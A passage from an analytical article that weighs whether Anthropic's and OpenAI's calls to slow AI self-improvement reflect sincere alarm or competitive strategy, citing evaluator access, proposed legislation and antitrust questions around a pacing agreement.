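Karpf also suspects that Anthropic wants an advantage over its rivals. He says it supports only regulation that helps it compete, such as requiring everyone to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have pulled so far ahead that others will struggle to catch them, and a general slowdown might preserve their lead. But a speed limit on self-improvement would restrain the leading companies first, and a company seeking protection would be unlikely to argue for stricter state laws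 and continued liability. The explanation is most plausible for Chinese rivals, whom Amodei openly wants to keep behind.

Much of the record also fits the view that these requests were safe to make because they were unlikely to be met. In June, Anthropic asked for an agreement between several countries and for a verification system that did not exist. Three months later, Altman could support a slowdown knowing that a binding agreement was legally risky and that the White House opposed one. Neither company lost its place in the race as a result. Amodei's proposed law may be another safe request if Congress is unlikely to pass it.

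Amodei kept to his position after Altman and Musk agreed with him. He gave METR access without waiting for a competitor to do the same, and he proposed a law that would remove one of the main excuses for not cooperating. The companies could further test their sincerity by drafting a pacing agreement and asking the Justice Department whether it would challenge it. American law allows them to ask before they sign anything. If the department would not clear the agreement, the companies would have a much better excuse than they had in September.

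Sincere alarm combined with great reluctance to fall behind explains the most. The alarm accounts for the access Anthropic gave evaluators and for Amodei's persistence after the share sale, while the reluctance accounts for the quick releases and for Pachocki's decision to pursue self-improvement despite his doubts. Admitting evaluators was a small sacrifice for a company of Anthropic's size. Delaying a model would be a larger one, because Anthropic would lose revenue whatever its rivals did. The length of any delay to its next model will therefore be better evidence of how much its leaders are willing to give up.
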